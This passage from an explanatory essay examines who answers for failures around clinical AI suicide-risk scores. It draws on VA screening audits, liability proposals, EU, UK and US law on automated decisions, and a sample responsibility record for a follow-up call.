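VHA's mental health office and a research centre shared the job of monitoring the screening. A leader at the centre told the inspectors that the centre had no authority to enforce compliance and that each hospital's leaders were ultimately responsible. More than half of the hospital staff interviewed said their colleagues saw screening as the suicide prevention team's job. The compliance target was 100% in one memo, between 81% and 95% in other documents, and "to be determined" on the official dashboard.

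The monthly figures didn't help either, because managers could see how many screenings a service had missed but not which patients or clinicians were involved. VHA chose this approach because it wanted staff to look ahead to patients due for screening rather than react to a score sheet. One hospital employee sympathised but said that in a busy shared clinic it was hard to know who needed help.

VA OIG's *National Review of Mental Health Integration and Suicide Risk Identification* (2026) found worse results in hearing clinics, which screened 22% of patients in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A leader in the suicide prevention office told inspectors that audiologists didn't count as healthcare providers, so they were expected to take the training for non-clinical staff. Another leader later acknowledged that VHA policy counted them as providers. At 15 facilities, hearing clinics screened nobody in two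 years, and about 29,000 of their patients used no other VHA service.

Emergency departments did much better, screening patients at more than 98% of visits in the six months after VHA began monitoring their screening in October 2023. Screening may be easier in an emergency department, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

VHA has since improved. In July 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation to clarify who was responsible for monitoring, and in May 2026 it closed the last of its six recommendations. By March 2026, staff had screened 88% of patients within the past year and evaluated 96% of those found to be at risk within 24 hours, according to Beecher Local's *VA suicide screening doubles after watchdog found mass failures* (2026). By the same calculation as before, about 84% of at-risk patients were both screened and evaluated within those times. The recommendations also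 covered training and targets, so the improvement can't be attributed to clearer responsibility alone, and more screening doesn't necessarily mean fewer suicides.

To avoid the same confusion, the imagined clinic should give each task one owner and tell the staff and the patient who that is.

### Ways to divide liability

Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pool their risk in an insurance scheme that covers AI-related harm. Actuaries would set the premiums. Patients might get compensation more easily, but the clinic would still have to find out why nobody made the call.

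Medical Protection wants strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it exists if that is at least probable. Companies can't use contracts to escape liability. The directive should also apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, but not in the rest of the UK.

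The UK may also start treating software and AI as products. The Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, provisionally proposed this in October 2026 in *Product liability*. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. Until Parliament changes the law, strict liability will typically cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. AI itself can't be liable because it isn't a legal person.

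Strict liability would work well if an update deleted the patient's alert, because software that loses alerts is plainly defective. But it would work badly for an ordinary wrong prediction. If a vendor tells the clinic that 95 of every 100 flagged patients will not attempt suicide, one false positive doesn't show that the software is defective. To show that, a patient would need results from many patients, such as the English test in which OxSATS predicted far more suicides than occurred. Because the hospital chose the threshold, it would still have to answer for that choice.

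### European Union law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. European regulators say that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so a doctor who signs whatever the software suggests doesn't take the decision outside Article 22.

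Detention clearly has a legal effect. Refusing someone a drug they need is probably significant enough, but a phone call that the patient can end probably isn't.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that produce scores. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold opioid risk scores in Europe could come under Article 22 if pharmacists nearly always turned away patients with high scores. The company couldn't then avoid the rule by saying that the pharmacist made the decision. But the case was about credit, so a court would still have to extend its reasoning to health care.

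Automated decisions that use health data face a stricter test, requiring either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Patients can also ask how the software reached a decision. In a 2025 case the court ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or a court rather than refuse to answer.

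Article 22 does little for the patient nobody called, because the staff failed rather than the software. The EU AI Act is more relevant to his case. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave the job to one nurse with no deputy and no time for it would struggle to show that it had supported her.

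Neither article binds hospitals yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The original Act put many medical devices in the second group, so a hospital needs to check how its score is classified.

### United Kingdom law

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy).

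Health data remains an exception, so the change gives hospitals less freedom than it gives shops. The ICO's draft guide *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists separate conditions for decisions that use such data: explicit consent, a contract, or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and organisations must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. In 2019 the ICO had already said that reviewers should weigh up a recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Under that test, a nurse who can't close an alert without acting on it isn't meaningfully involved.

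The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, was also drafting guidance on AI liability in mid-2026, the health department told Pulse (2026).

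### United States law

US federal law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies this condition and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation.

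A suicide risk score fits this exemption poorly. A nurse can read the patient's notes, but she can't work out how 650 predictors combined to produce a score of 4%. If a vendor claims the exemption anyway, the hospital should ask the vendor to show how a nurse would check a score.

A 2024 federal rule prohibits health care providers that receive federal funding from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Simon's model uses age and sex, and psychiatric diagnoses may count as measures of disability, so the rule probably applies to similar scores. A hospital keeps these duties even if it buys the score from a vendor.

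### What the medical profession says

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. It wants AI to support physicians' judgement, not replace it, and it wants physicians to keep the final say over clinical decisions. In the guidance that Lawton's group discusses, NHS England similarly says that a health professional must make the final decision.

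These statements agree with Simon's principle, and they are essential for detention. But a physician who has the final say over a patient can still lack control over the threshold, the staffing or the choice of vendor. A hospital that adopts only the part of the principle about clinicians' final say creates the liability sink that Lawton's group describes. Alongside its promise that clinicians decide, the hospital should publish the names of the people who control those other decisions.

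### A responsibility record

The record below is for one action, a phone call after a missed visit. The names and details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Call a patient who missed his 10 a.m. visit today |
| Named decider | Ana Reyes, nurse |
| Deputy | Tom Okafor, nurse, who takes over at 2 p.m. if Reyes hasn't opened the entry |
| Time limit | 5 p.m. today; at 4 p.m. an unopened entry goes to Ruth Lind, the service manager, who must find someone to call |
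| Answers for the score and threshold | Dr Priya Nair, medical director, who approved this version and the 2% threshold in June |
| Evidence seen | The alert, the notes of his last two visits, and a pharmacy record showing that he collected his prescription yesterday |
| Decision and reason | "Called at 2.40. He lost his job last week and didn't want to tell his therapist. No thoughts of suicide. He accepted a visit on Thursday and a call from me tomorrow." |
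| Patient's route of complaint | The hospital's complaints office, which is independent of the clinic and replies within ten working days; he can ask why the clinic called, see this record and have errors corrected |

The clinic fills in the names, the time limit and the complaint route when it draws up the rota, and the software copies them into each entry. The nurse adds only what she saw, what she decided and why. That should take her about two minutes, whereas a long form would leave her less time for calls.

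The times and the other names in the record protect the nurse, who could otherwise be blamed because her name comes first. If Reyes is at home with flu on the Tuesday the patient misses his visit, the record shows that she never opened the entry, and Okafor has it by 2 p.m. If the rota has no deputy, Lind has to explain why. If Lind has no one to send because the hospital refused to pay for a second nurse, she writes that down, and the complaints office takes the question to the executives who refused.
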